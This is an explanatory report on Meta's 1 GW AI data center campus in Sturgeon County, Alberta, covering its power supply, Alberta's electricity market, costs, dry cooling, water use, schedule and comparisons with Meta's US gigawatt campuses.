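# Meta's first Canadian data center: the 1 GW campus in Sturgeon County, Alberta

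## The project in outline and how Alberta's electricity system works

Meta is building a data center campus for artificial intelligence (AI) in Sturgeon County, north of Edmonton, Alberta's capital. Meta executives announced the project in Calgary on 8 July 2026, alongside the province's premier, Danielle Smith. Meta put its size at 1 gigawatt (GW) and its cost at more than C$13 billion (about US$9.2 billion), and said it would be the company's first data center in Canada and its 33rd worldwide. Capital Power, an Edmonton company that owns power stations, announced the same day that it would supply 250 megawatts (MW) under a long-term contract. Six days earlier, the Calgary company Pembina Pipeline and its partners had committed to building the Greenlight Electricity Centre, a 932 MW gas-fired plant, for Meta's data center, though they did not name the customer.

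### Why the size of a data center is in megawatts

The Government of Alberta's website for residents, *AI Data Centres in Alberta*, describes a data center as "a warehouse full of computers". Traditional data centers mostly store and deliver data such as email, photographs, films and medical records. An AI data center holds thousands of specialized chips that work together as one machine to train AI models or use them to answer people's questions. The industry calls the largest sites "hyperscale"; a handful of technology companies build them to run services for very large numbers of users.

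Developers quote the size of a data center campus in megawatts or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW) because floor area is a poor guide to what it can do. The number of chips it can run depends on how much electricity it can draw at once for the chips and their cooling equipment. Electricity is also hard to get quickly, since a new plant or power line takes years.

A megawatt is a unit of power, which is a rate, like the flow of water from a tap. Energy is the total that has flowed after some time, and its unit here is the megawatt-hour (MWh): one megawatt running for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1,000 MW campus running flat out all year would use

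1,000 MW × 8,760 h = 8,760,000 MWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

In practice the draw varies a little. When the province estimated Meta's grid fees, it assumed a load factor of 90%, meaning an average draw of 90% of the maximum. At that load factor, 1,000 MW comes to about 7.9 TWh a year. A Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg ran as *Meta to build $13 billion Alberta data centre, its first in Canada* (2026) compared the campus's consumption to that of 800,000 homes, or 10 or 11 MWh a year per home.

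A grid operator has to manage power, because supply must equal load (the electricity that customers are drawing) at every moment. Meta's promise to match the site's electricity use with clean and renewable energy covers how many megawatt-hours Meta buys, but does not specify which plants are running when the chips need power.

### Competing generators and an hourly price

Unlike most provincial governments in Canada, Alberta's has never owned the electricity company. The Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), which runs the province's grid and wholesale market, gives a short history of the system in its *Guide to understanding Alberta’s electricity market*. Three companies used to serve most of the province, each with its own plants, lines and territory, and a regulator set their rates based on their costs. Today power plant owners compete to sell into a single market, the power pool.

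AESO's *Determining the Wholesale Market Price for Electricity* (2025) explains how the price is set. Generators offer blocks of power, each at a price. The AESO ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive in a list called the merit order, and its controllers work up the list until supply meets demand. The last block they accept sets the price for that minute. The pool price is the average of the sixty one-minute prices in the hour. All suppliers receive the price of the most expensive accepted offer, even if their own offers were lower, according to the provincial Utilities Consumer Advocate's *How Alberta's electricity generation market works*.

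The AESO gives an example with five offers: 10 MW at C$10 per MWh, 20 MW at C$20, 50 MW at C$40, 55 MW at C$50 and 25 MW at C$80. If load is 80 MW, the first three offers cover it exactly and the price is C$40. If load then rises by 40 MW, the controllers take 40 MW of the C$50 block, and the price becomes C$50 for all 120 MW, including the 80 MW that previously cost C$40. The 50% increase in load raises the hourly bill by about 88%, from C$3,200 to C$6,000.

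That is the basic reason a very large new customer matters to everyone else on the system. The power it draws from the grid forces the controllers further up the merit order, unless new generation adds cheap offers lower down. Electricity that a customer makes on its own site has no such effect. The Greenlight plant is planned to work this way. Pembina Pipeline's *Pembina approves Greenlight power project investment* (2026) describes the partners as a "behind-the-meter" provider, meaning the power reaches the data center on the customer's side of the meter, without first crossing the public grid.

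Alberta has an "energy-only" market, in which generators are paid for the energy they produce but not for being available to produce it. They have to recover the cost of building their plants from hours when the price is high. The Utilities Consumer Advocate notes that some generators offer power at a very high price during times of high demand to recover these costs, a practice known as economic withholding. Selling power at the pool price is called merchant generation, and the income from it is uneven. A long-term contract with a data center gives a plant's owner steadier income. Capital Power's *Powering What's Next* (2026) describes the company's agreement with Meta as the sale of a fixed block of power at agreed terms, which turns existing generation into predictable revenue. The contract sets who pays whom and how much, while plants still feed the common grid and customers still draw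 from it.

### The wires, and who decides what

Unlike power generation, which is competitive, high-voltage transmission is a monopoly service in Alberta. About 26,000 kilometers of line connect 235 generating units. The AESO plans the network, and companies known as transmission facility owners build and run it, mostly each in its own territory. The Utilities Consumer Advocate lists AltaLink, ATCO Electric, EPCOR and ENMAX among these companies. Meta names AltaLink as one of the partners with which it planned the campus's power supply.

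Customers pay for the wires separately from the energy, so a customer with a fixed-price energy contract still owes a transmission charge for using the grid. AESO's *Quarterly Stakeholder Report* for the end of 2025 puts the year's wires costs at C$2,027.9 million, or 82% of the C$2,465.0 million that the AESO spent on operating the system. Most of the rest went on reserves and on the power that lines lose as heat. A new customer may raise other customers' bills by increasing the pool price, but may also lower them by taking over part of the fixed cost of the lines.

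The AESO decides whether and when a large customer may connect. It set an interim province-wide limit of 1,200 MW for data centers and other large loads, and most of that went to the Meta campus. The Alberta Utilities Commission (AUC), the regulator, approves power plants and transmission lines, oversees what companies like AltaLink may charge, and approves or rejects the market rules that the AESO proposes. A third body, the Market Surveillance Administrator, monitors generators and can ask the AUC to fine them.

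The transmission network feeds distribution lines, which carry power at 25,000 volts or less from local substations to homes and businesses. A 1 GW campus is far too big for distribution lines, but smaller data centers can use them, and by the end of 2026 the AESO was writing rules for those that do.

### How big the system is

The power plants on Alberta's grid had a combined maximum output of 23,393 MW at the end of July 2026, according to the Government of Alberta's *By the numbers*. The province's record hourly demand is 12,785 MW, set on 11 December 2025. The campus's announced size of 1,000 MW equals about 8% of that record. The campus may grow to 1,800 MW, which would equal 14%.

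Installed capacity is nearly double the record peak, but that gap overstates the spare supply because plants close for maintenance or break down, and wind farms produce only what the wind allows. The record peak came between five and six on a December evening, after dark, when solar panels produce nothing. A data center runs around the clock, so it adds to demand at the peak too.

The campus would also add demand unusually quickly. The Market Surveillance Administrator's *Wholesale Market Report Q4 2025* shows that Alberta's demand grew by 2% from 2024 to 2025, and that the new demand record was 401 MW above the old one. The campus's 1,000 MW is about two and a half times the increase in the record.

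### Five power figures that reports confuse

Published figures for the project's size, or the size of its power supply, range from 250 to 1,800 MW. On the day of the announcement, the Government of Alberta's *Meta makes historic investment in Alberta* (2026) mistakenly described Greenlight as a 970 MW plant. The plant's capacity is 932 MW, while 970 MW is the campus's grid allocation, and the province's later table of figures lists the two separately. The same day, Meta gave the project's size as 1 GW, but the Pembina Institute's *Alberta’s decision to power new data centre with gas* (2026) called it an 1,800 MW data center. The institute is an energy think tank with no connection to the pipeline company. The Star's version of a Reuters report, *Meta to build US$9bil Alberta DC, its first in Canada* (2026), gives both figures, describing a 1 GW site that Meta will build with the ability to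 scale up to 1.8 GW.

| Figure | What it measures | Date, where known |
|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | The block of power that Capital Power has agreed to supply from its Alberta plants | From the second half of 2028 |
| 932 MW | The maximum output of the Greenlight gas plant | In service in the second half of 2030 |
| 970 MW | The load that the AESO has allowed the campus to connect to the grid | Part of the AESO's first phase of allocations |
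| 1,000 MW | The campus as Meta announced it | Construction through 2029 |
| 1,800 MW | The campus's draw at full build-out, from the grid and on-site plant together | No date |

The gas plant's 932 MW and the grid connection's 970 MW can be added together because they are separate ways for power to reach the site. They total 1,902 MW, slightly more than the 1,800 MW the full build-out would need. Capital Power's 250 MW arrives over the grid, so it is part of the 970 MW. Greenlight's owners also have permits to expand their plant to 1,864 MW, a figure close to 1,800 MW but one that describes generation rather than consumption.

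Capital Power's agreement is for 250 MW, a quarter of the announced campus and about 14% of the full one. The most common misunderstanding is that the company will supply the whole site. Readers could easily get that impression from the phrase "supplied through" in the summary above BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* interview with Capital Power's chief executive, Avik Dey. Asked in the interview whether the site would run entirely on natural gas, Dey answered that no single source would physically supply it and that its power would come from the Alberta market.

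The contract runs for more than ten years from the second half of 2028 (Capital Power, 2026), so it will overlap with the Greenlight gas plant for most of its term. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Big tech picks Alberta for its first Canadian data centre* incorrectly presented it as just a stopgap until the plant opens.

The campus should start drawing power in the second half of 2028, about two years before the dedicated Greenlight plant opens. Reports that the campus will run on Alberta's grid are correct for that period, when the grid will have to supply all the power the campus uses. Capital Power's contract will cover the first 250 MW. After 2030, Greenlight should be able to meet most of the load of a 1,000 MW campus.

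### Timeline to December 2026

- 2025: News reports named Meta as the likely customer for the Greenlight plant, as RBN Energy recalled the following summer. Meta confirmed nothing.
- 6 October 2025: Pembina and its partner Kineticor announced that the project had a grid allocation, then 907 MW, and an agreement for the purchase of land, according to TipRanks' *Pembina Pipeline advances Greenlight Electricity Centre project*.
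- December 2025: Capital Power signed a binding memorandum to supply 250 MW to a data center developer it did not name, as told in The Deep Dive's *Capital Power Secures 250MW Data Center Deal Following Ottawa-Alberta Energy Agreement*. In Pembina Pipeline's *2026 Guidance and Business Update* (2025) the company reported that the land sale had closed.
- January 2026: Michael Elias, an analyst at TD Securities, wrote that Meta was planning a data center of more than a gigawatt in Edmonton, as EnergyNow (2026) later reported.
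- May 2026: Sturgeon County issued a permit for grading the site, according to the project listing of the Government of Alberta.
- 2 July 2026: Greenlight's owners made their final investment decision, the point at which they committed the money to build the plant.
- 8 July 2026: Meta announced the campus and broke ground. Capital Power named Meta as its customer.
- 17 September 2026: Construction was well underway, as Weisberg (2026), in *Construction progress at Meta AI data centre*, reported from the site.
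- November 2026: The provincial government tabled Bill 42, which shifts authority over data center approvals from municipalities to the province, as MacPherson (2026), in *Alberta's ‘Raise the Bar’ Data Centre Promises Missing from New Bill*, reported.
- 2 December 2026: The AESO announced that data centers on local distribution lines would also have to come with new generation equal to their load. It plans to file the rules with the AUC in January 2027 and has yet to settle how they will treat projects already in progress, according to Calgary Dispatch's *AESO plans new power rules for data centres on Alberta’s local grids* (2026).
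- 3 December 2026: Bill 42 received royal assent.

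## The Sturgeon County campus: site, cost, design and schedule

The campus site is at 56111 Range Road 223 in Alberta's Industrial Heartland, a belt of refineries and petrochemical plants. Crews began leveling the ground under a May 2026 permit from Sturgeon County. The site covers 1,750 acres, or about 7 square kilometers, making it much larger than Vancouver's Stanley Park (Castaldo, 2026, *Meta to spend $13-billion to build AI data centre in Alberta*).

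Meta plans about 2.9 million square feet (270,000 square meters) of floor space, which would cover only 4% of the site even if every building had a single story. CTV News and others likened the campus to 33 Canadian football fields, which matches the floor space, but the site is about 26 times larger. Besides the computer halls, a campus of this scale usually has substations, backup power systems, offices, security buildings and equipment yards, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Canadian AI Data Center*.

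### Industrial land with a power connection

The land has been zoned for heavy industry for several decades, as the county's mayor, Alanna Hnatiw, noted in a column by Varcoe (2026), *Data Centre Progress in Alberta Set to Speed Up*. The county added data centers to its zoning bylaw in 2022 and allowed them as an industrial use in 2025. The nearest neighbor is a farm about 1.2 kilometers away, and a small residential community lies about 4.3 kilometers away, according to *Sturgeon County residents call for transparency on data centres* (Swensrude, 2026), although the Government of Alberta describes the Heartland as a zone without farming, housing or food production. The distance to the farm is about twice the 600-meter setback that the province proposed for large data centers in its November 2026 bill.

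Under an October 2025 agreement, Meta bought the land, with a power connection included, from Pembina and the Greenlight partnership, which will also sell it electricity. Pembina's share of the price was about C$190 million. If the sale covered the whole site, that share alone works out at about C$109,000 an acre. Pembina (2026) deducts the money from its investment in the gas plant, leaving a net investment of about C$2.1 billion.

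Meta gave general reasons for choosing the county, citing a "talented workforce, reliable infrastructure, and strong community partners" in a statement carried by w.media's *Meta plans its first AI data center in Alberta, Canada* (2026). Invest Alberta, the provincial investment agency, gave more specific reasons in *Meta makes one of the largest private-sector investments in Canadian history*: available energy, predictable regulation, a site ready for building and the capacity of local infrastructure.

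The land deal is better evidence of why Meta chose the site. The land came with a grid allocation that gave access to power as early as 2027. Only one other project had a share of the AESO's limit, so almost no other land in Alberta could have come with that much grid power. The Heartland also had gas supplies and a workforce used to building large plants, as a county official argued in Taproot Edmonton's *Sturgeon County leverages industrial zone for data centres* (2025).

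Accounts differ on how Meta came to choose Sturgeon County. Alberta's technology minister, Nate Glubish, recalled that Meta's executives "had not yet heard of Alberta" when he and other officials met them in Silicon Valley two years earlier (Potkins, 2026, *Meta to spend $13B on sprawling Alberta data-centre complex*). Gary Demasi, the Meta vice-president in charge of data center strategy, credited Glubish with bringing the province to the company's attention. Hnatiw says the county never sought data centers and that the companies' site selectors found it. Both accounts may be right, since the province could have attracted Meta's interest and left the company to choose the county. Meta and the province also expected less opposition to a site among refineries than to one near homes, but within a week some residents were complaining about the lack of consultation.

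### What Meta will run there

Meta describes the campus as optimized for its own AI workloads, which serve its social networks and wearable devices. Lewis (2026) reports in *Meta Chooses Alberta for $13B First Canadian Data Centre* that more than 3.5 billion people use the company's products. Meta does not say in its announcement how much of the computing will go to training new models and how much to running finished ones.

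Some of the campus's capacity could serve other businesses. Meta has been planning a cloud service that would sell access to AI models and computing power on its own servers, according to Quartz, which did not link the service to Alberta specifically.

Glubish has also described Alberta's data centers as a source of "sovereign compute", meaning computing capacity that can protect Canadian intellectual property. That description fits this campus poorly, because Meta's announcement reserves no capacity for Canadian users. Data Center Frontier contrasts the campus with the projects of the Canadian telephone companies Bell and Telus, which market their capacity to Canadian companies, researchers and public institutions.

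### What the C$13 billion pays for

Meta's announcement doesn't break down the C$13 billion. According to the Government of Alberta's table of project figures, the sum excludes the AI chips inside the buildings and the Greenlight plant, which costs another C$4.6 billion. That leaves the buildings and, presumably, their electrical and cooling systems.

Spread over the announced size, the cost is

C$13 billion ÷ 1,000 MW = C$13 million per MW, or about US$9.2 million.

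The contractor, Clark Builders, lists the same C$13 billion cost and the same floor area on its project page, *Sturgeon Data Centre*, but gives the capacity as "approximately 1.6 GW of compute capacity". At 1.6 GW, the cost would be C$8.1 million per MW. Clark Builders does not define compute capacity, and Meta and the province both put the project at 1 GW, so C$13 million per MW is the safer figure.

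The chips cost far more than the buildings. In June 2026, before Meta confirmed the project, Carson Kearl of the energy analytics firm Enverus told Varcoe that a 1 GW data center would typically cost about US$60 billion to build, including equipment. The Calgary investment firm Peters & Co. had just estimated that Greenlight and one other proposed project, totaling 2.6 GW, would together require nearly C$200 billion, or just under C$77 billion per gigawatt. Chips made up more than half of that investment. The table converts these figures at the exchange rate implied by the announcement.

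| Cost per gigawatt | C$ billion | US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's announced investment, without chips or power plant | 13 | 9.2 |
| Peters & Co., total investment | 77 | 54 |
| Enverus, typical complete facility | 85 | 60 |

A rough estimate of the campus's cost with its computers installed is C$80 billion, about six times the announced sum. The chips alone would account for at least C$38 billion, based on the Peters & Co. figures. The real total will depend on which chips Meta buys, when it buys them and how full it packs the halls, none of which is public.

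Because the chips come from overseas, Peters & Co. also estimated how much would be spent in Alberta itself, at more than C$50 billion for the two projects, or about C$19 billion per gigawatt. Meta's C$13 billion and Greenlight's C$4.6 billion add up to C$17.6 billion, which is close enough to the per-gigawatt estimate to support the province's reading that the announced sum excludes the chips.

At the Enverus price of US$60 billion, the campus would be a large purchase even for Meta. Castaldo reported that the company expected to spend US$125 billion to US$145 billion on all capital projects in 2026, so the campus would equal more than two-fifths of that year's budget, though Meta would spread the cost over several years. The excluded part also matters to Alberta, because the province's data center levy is based on the value of the computing equipment.

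Meta has promised about C$60 million more to improve local roads and water infrastructure, or about 0.5% of the announced investment. It will also pay the full cost of the campus's water and wastewater service and start an annual grant program for local nonprofit groups. It also plans network investments that should help the region accommodate other large developments, according to Lewis. The province expects those investments to link Alberta more closely to data networks in the rest of North America.

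### How the cooling works

A chip turns practically all the electricity it draws into heat. A campus drawing 1,000 MW therefore has to get rid of about 1,000 MW of heat, day and night. Meta plans to do this with a closed loop of liquid and with dry cooling. It has not published the temperatures, but the chipmaker NVIDIA has published those of its own latest system, which works on the same principle. BNN Bloomberg's *Keeping cool* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* supply most of the details:

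1. Coolant flows through the server racks, in channels that sit directly on the hottest parts of the chips. NVIDIA's coolant is three-quarters water and one-quarter propylene glycol, an antifreeze, and arrives at up to 45 °C.
2. The coolant absorbs heat from the chips and leaves the rack at about 55 °C.
3. Pumps send it outdoors to the dry coolers, which are large coils with metal fins, like a car's radiator. Fans blow outdoor air across the fins, and the air carries the heat away.
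4. The coolant, back at 45 °C, returns to the chips.

At that 10-degree rise, removing 1,000 MW would take a flow of roughly 25 tonnes of coolant a second across the campus. The operator fills the loop once, and the same coolant keeps circulating without evaporating in normal operation.

A conventional cooling tower brings warm water into contact with air, and the water that evaporates carries away heat. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, and one megawatt running for a year produces about 31.5 trillion joules, so removing all that heat by evaporation would take about 13 million liters. NVIDIA's lower figure for conventional cooling towers, 2.6 million gallons (9.8 million liters) per megawatt per year, is plausible because some of the heat warms the air instead of evaporating water.

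### What dry cooling costs on hot days

Dry coolers cannot cool the coolant below the outside air temperature. Marina Freire-Gormaly, a mechanical engineer at York University, told BNN Bloomberg that closed loops suit Alberta's climate and work best in winter. She was curious how Meta's design would handle Edmonton's summer heat.

The Government of Alberta argues in *How do data centres use water?* that outside air can cool the system whenever it is cooler than the coolant, and that with coolant at 45 °C this is true in Alberta every day of the year. That is a fair argument that the system can run without water, but it leaves out how much harder the fans have to work on warm days. At 0 °C, air can warm by up to 55 degrees before it is as hot as the coolant leaving the chips. At 30 °C, it can warm by only 25 degrees, so the fans have to move more than twice as much air to remove the same heat,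 and their power use rises faster than the airflow does.

If the fans cannot keep up, the operator can switch on chillers, refrigeration machines that cool the liquid below the outdoor temperature but use considerably more electricity. Ali Heydari, who directs data center cooling at NVIDIA, told DataCenterNews that some climates might need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. That estimate assumes very warm coolant, so the chillers will run more often if Meta uses cooler liquid.

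Katrina Ingram of Ethically Aligned AI objected in July that closed-loop cooling uses more energy, but whether it does depends on the system it is compared with. NVIDIA acknowledges that evaporative cooling uses much less electricity than chillers, and Data Center Frontier notes that dry cooling may use more than evaporative systems in some weather. Neither gives a figure. A warm-liquid loop saves a great deal of energy compared with older data centers that relied on chillers. Cooling has historically taken up to 40% of a data center's electricity, and NVIDIA cites industry estimates that each extra degree in the temperature of a chiller plant cuts cooling energy costs by about 4%. NVIDIA sells the hardware and so has a reason to emphasize the savings, but the loop clearly does use less energy than those older systems.

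Meta has its own reason to keep the cooling load small. Its grid connection can supply at most 970 MW, so any power used by fans or chillers is unavailable for chips. A 1% increase in the campus's draw on a hot afternoon would be about 10 MW.

### Water use compared with a cooling tower's

Meta says the cooling system will need no water in normal operation, but that the campus will still need water for washrooms, kitchens, fire protection and equipment maintenance. News reports tend to conflate the two statements. Demasi said at the July news conference that the campus would use less water in a year than a typical Alberta golf course. CTV News quotes a slightly different version from the company's plans, with "a 50 acre canola farm in the region" as the alternative comparison.

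Neither comparison gives a volume of water, but the second allows a rough estimate. If a canola field uses half a meter of water a year, including rain, which is a generous allowance, 50 acres would use about 100 million liters. At NVIDIA's rate, conventional cooling towers for a 1,000 MW campus would use about 9.8 billion liters a year, nearly a hundred times as much. At the full 1,800 MW, they would use almost 18 billion liters. Even if the campus used several times as much water as Meta claims, its design would still save nearly all the water that cooling towers would use.

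The claim covers only the running campus, not its construction, which also needs water, or the power plants, which can use it too. In July it was still unclear how the Greenlight plant would be cooled, according to BNN Bloomberg. Meta says it publishes each site's water withdrawals every year, so outsiders should be able to check the campus's figure after it opens. The plans also include rainwater capture and water-saving fixtures.

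A promise to use little water does not rule out wastewater problems. In the week of the announcement, a data center affiliated with Meta in Wyoming flushed wastewater contaminated with bacteria into public sewers, according to BetaKit's *Meta to build Canada’s largest data centre north of Edmonton*.

The heat goes into the surrounding air. Researchers led by the University of Cambridge estimated that land surface temperature around AI data centers rose by an average of 2 °C after they started up, with some effect detectable up to 10 kilometers away, according to BNN Bloomberg. The farm and the residential community near Meta's site are within that distance. However, surface temperature differs from the air temperature that residents feel, and replacing fields with roofs and pavement can also raise surface temperature. Freire-Gormaly suggested piping the waste heat to nearby buildings instead,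 but Meta's announcement includes no plan to do so.

### Contractors, permits and schedule

The general contractor is Frost Collective, a joint venture between Clark Builders and PCL Construction. It works as a construction manager, planning and coordinating the job while other companies carry out much of the work in separate packages. The engineering firm Stantec and the energy technology company SLB are also on the team. Meta expects about 3,000 workers on site at the peak.

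The county's grading permit let crews start shaping the ground before Meta had publicly acknowledged the project. Hnatiw has said residents had their chance to comment when the county changed its zoning bylaw in 2022 and 2025. Those changes concerned data centers in general, and Meta had not confirmed its plans at either point. Leo Morawski, who lives 15 kilometers from the site and does not necessarily oppose the campus, said he had expected open houses about the project. Meta also needs provincial approval for its water use under Alberta's *Water Act*.

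Clark Builders' undated project page describes planning, procurement and site preparation as in progress, an earlier stage than Weisberg reported in September.

Meta expects the campus to be operating two to three years after the announcement, between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The Government of Alberta's registry of major projects lists a three-year schedule, with construction continuing through 2029. The dates are compatible because Meta will build in phases and can switch on the first halls while crews are still working on later ones. Capital Power's contract starts in the second half of 2028, which suggests an opening toward the early end of Meta's range. That would still be later than 2027, when Pembina said grid power could first be available.

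Invest Alberta describes two phases that would together use about 970 MW from the grid, but it gives no size or opening date for either. Any growth to 1.8 GW would be in addition to these phases, and Meta declined to give Potkins a timeline for it. Michael Elias of TD Securities thought the site could eventually reach 6 GW, which would be more than three times the Greenlight plant's permitted capacity and nearly half of Alberta's record demand.

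Delivery times are the most obvious threat to the 2028 opening. Data Center Frontier notes that large transformers, switchgear, heat exchangers and cooling equipment often take a long time to arrive. The first halls need all of this equipment before they can run any chips.

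## Meta's other gigawatt campuses

Sturgeon County is one of at least five campuses of a gigawatt or more that Meta is building or has begun to use. Four others are in the United States: Lebanon in Indiana, El Paso in Texas, Prometheus in Ohio and Hyperion in Louisiana. Hyperion is by far the largest. On 13 July 2026, five days after the Calgary announcement, Meta raised Hyperion's planned capacity from 2 GW to 5 GW and its cost to more than US$50 billion. The table gives all costs in US dollars.

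| Campus | Capacity | Announced cost | Cost per MW | Power source | Opening | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon County, Alberta | 1 GW | US$9.2 billion | US$9.2 million | Alberta's grid, then mostly a dedicated gas plant | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | 200–300 (estimate) |
| Lebanon, Indiana | 1 GW | More than US$10 billion | About US$10 million | Grid, through a local cooperative | Late 2027 or early 2028 | 300 |
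| El Paso, Texas | 1 GW | US$10 billion | US$10 million | Grid, through the local utility | 2028 | 100 in the 2025 plan |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 5 GW | More than US$50 billion | About US$10 million | Ten new plants on a utility's grid | In phases, the first 2 GW by 2030 | About 1,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 1 GW | – | – | Grid and on-site generation | First phase running by October 2026 | – |

The job estimate for Sturgeon County uses the ratios at Hyperion (one permanent job per 5 MW) and Lebanon (one per 3.3 MW). Prometheus has no comparable cost because it occupies several buildings, some of them rented.

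The Lebanon campus is the closest match to the Alberta one. Meta announced it in February 2026, five months before Sturgeon County, with the same capacity and a slightly higher cost. The El Paso campus now looks similar, but Meta put its cost at US$1.5 billion in October 2025 and raised that to US$10 billion in March 2026. The first figure would be US$1.5 million per MW for a full gigawatt, which is far too little for data center buildings, so it presumably covered only an early stage.

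### What the announced costs cover

Lake (2026), in *Meta’s AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion*, points out that the price of the Hyperion campus quintupled in less than two years. Its planned capacity grew by only two and a half times, so the cost per megawatt doubled, from about US$5 million to US$10 million. This is a reason for caution about inferring a standard price for a gigawatt from the similar costs per megawatt in the table.

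A third figure for Hyperion is higher still. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture that valued the project's buildings and infrastructure at roughly US$27 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta expands colossal Hyperion AI supercluster plans to 5GW*. The plan was then for about 2 GW, so the valuation works out to US$13.5 million per MW. This is probably the best guide to the cost of a finished campus without chips, since outside investors were putting money into the project. At the same rate, Sturgeon County would cost US$13.5 billion, or about C$19 billion, nearly 50% more than Meta announced.

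Meta's US$50 billion for Hyperion cannot cover a full set of chips. Enverus estimates that a complete facility costs US$60 billion per gigawatt, so 5 GW would cost US$300 billion. The announcement does not break down the US$50 billion, which may include some equipment that the Alberta figure leaves out.

The capacities may not measure the same thing either. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* lists Hyperion at 5 GW of "IT capacity", the power available to the computers, excluding cooling. Meta has not said whether Sturgeon County's 1 GW is IT capacity or the whole campus's power draw.

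Hyperion will have nearly 10 million square feet for its 5 GW, or about 2 million per gigawatt, the same ratio as in its original plan. At that density, Sturgeon County's 2.9 million square feet would hold about 1.45 GW. By this rough comparison, the buildings in the C$13 billion plan may have room for more than the announced gigawatt, which would fit the contractor's figure of 1.6 GW of compute capacity. Meta could also be putting less capacity in each square foot in Alberta.

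The Sturgeon County site has room to grow. Hyperion's site was 2,250 acres until Meta bought another 1,400 acres next to it in late 2025, according to *Meta Expands Louisiana Data Center Campus To 5GW* (Oladimeji, 2026). For 5 GW, that comes to 730 acres per gigawatt. At the same density, Sturgeon County's 1,750 acres would hold 2.4 GW, well above the 1.8 GW Meta has mentioned.

### Who builds the power plants

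Hyperion gets its electricity from Entergy Louisiana, a regulated utility that also serves households. Entergy is building ten new power plants and 240 miles (about 390 kilometers) of transmission lines for the campus, and Lake reports that Meta is paying for all of it. Seven of the plants, covered by the companies' latest agreement, will burn natural gas and alone supply more than 5.2 GW. That is slightly more than the computers can draw, which leaves a little for cooling. In Sturgeon County, the dedicated gas plant is a little smaller than the announced campus, and the Alberta grid will supply the rest.

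Meta has made clean-energy promises for both campuses. Louisiana Economic Development's December 2024 announcement of the original project, *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*, included a promise to match all of Hyperion's electricity use with clean and renewable energy. Tom's Hardware reports that the Entergy agreement supports up to 2.5 GW of new solar power. If the panels average a quarter of their maximum output, 2.5 GW would produce about 5.5 TWh a year, or about a seventh of the roughly 39 TWh the campus would use at a 90% load factor. The agreement also covers potential nuclear development, including raising the output of Entergy's Waterford 3 reactor, but Meta will probably have to buy a great deal of clean energy elsewhere.

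Entergy expects Meta's payments to save its other customers more than US$2 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that this projection covers 20 years, which works out to about US$100 million a year. The utility's president, Phillip May, says Meta will pay the full cost of the infrastructure for its data center during a 20-year service agreement.

Consumer advocates doubt that this is enough protection. In January 2026 the environmental law group Earthjustice, acting for two other organizations, asked Louisiana's utility regulator to investigate the Blue Owl venture. One of the two, the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the financing might leave customers with even less protection. The venture owns the buildings and leases them to Meta for an initial four years, with options to extend. The regulator declined in February to investigate. Meta's 20-year power contract partly addresses the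 objection, but gas plants can last longer than that, and other customers could then have to pay for them.

Alberta's system shifts that risk to the private investors who own the Greenlight plant. They cannot add the cost of an unwanted plant to household bills, so they will bear the loss if Meta leaves.

Louisiana also offered Meta a much larger tax break. A 2024 law exempts data centers built before 2029 from sales tax on their equipment for 20 years, and the state's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, said Meta would not have considered Louisiana without it. Alberta instead charges a levy on computing equipment. Meta's willingness to build there anyway suggests that it valued early access to power more than a tax exemption.

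Construction has disrupted the area around Hyperion more than it is likely to disrupt Sturgeon County. Hyperion will employ 7,500 construction workers at its peak in Richland Parish, which has about 20,000 people. Lake describes heavier traffic, rising rents and attempted evictions, but also higher pay for local drivers and bonuses of more than US$50,000 for some teachers, funded by local sales tax revenue that will fall when construction ends. The Sturgeon County project is expected to employ 3,000 workers at its peak, and many of them could live in nearby Edmonton, which has more than a million people.

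### Prometheus and the rush to open

Prometheus, near New Albany, Ohio, is the furthest along of the five. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), an article on Meta's engineering blog, says the cluster's first phase made possible Muse, the company's new family of AI models.

Meta got there partly by putting servers in large tents instead of ordinary buildings. *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026) describes tents that take three months to erect and draw power from jet engines. A permanent campus like the one in Sturgeon County takes two to three years. Each tent houses hardware worth far more than the tent itself, so a delay in opening leaves very expensive chips idle.

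Hyperion will also open in stages. The original plan had nine buildings, with the last due by 2030. Oladimeji notes that Meta has not published a timeline for the larger version. Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth* gives 2030 as the opening date, but that date fits the completion of the original plan better than the opening of its first buildings.

### Alberta's share of the total

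The claim that Sturgeon County will be Meta's largest site outside the United States is correct for planned capacity. Meta's established campuses abroad, in Sweden, Ireland, Denmark and Singapore, date from before the company built on this scale, and it planned the Singapore campus at about 150 MW. The older sites will have more operating capacity until the Alberta halls open in around 2028. The claim also excludes any computing that Meta rents from other companies abroad.

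Sturgeon County accounts for 1 GW, or 11%, of the 9 GW announced across Meta's five gigawatt-scale campuses. If it grows to 1.8 GW and the others stay as planned, its share will rise to 18%. It also accounts for about 12% of the US$79 billion announced for the four campuses with published costs. Hyperion accounts for more than half of the total capacity and of the total published cost.

### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

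Meta expects to spend US$135 billion to US$145 billion on capital projects in 2026. The top of the range is the same as in July, but Meta has since raised the bottom twice, from US$125 billion to US$130 billion and then, in October, to US$135 billion. The total includes principal payments on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Accounting rules treat such leases much like purchases made with a loan.

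Meta's spending rose to US$34.9 billion in the third quarter, from US$31 billion in the second and US$19.4 billion a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). At that pace, Meta spends the announced cost of the Sturgeon County campus about every 24 days.

Meta has declined to give a capital spending figure for 2027, but expects to keep investing heavily in its core business and new AI projects, according to the Chinese financial news service Yicai's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026). Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, put industry-wide capital spending on technology infrastructure at US$404 billion in 2025 and US$790 billion in 2026, with US$1.2 trillion expected in 2027.

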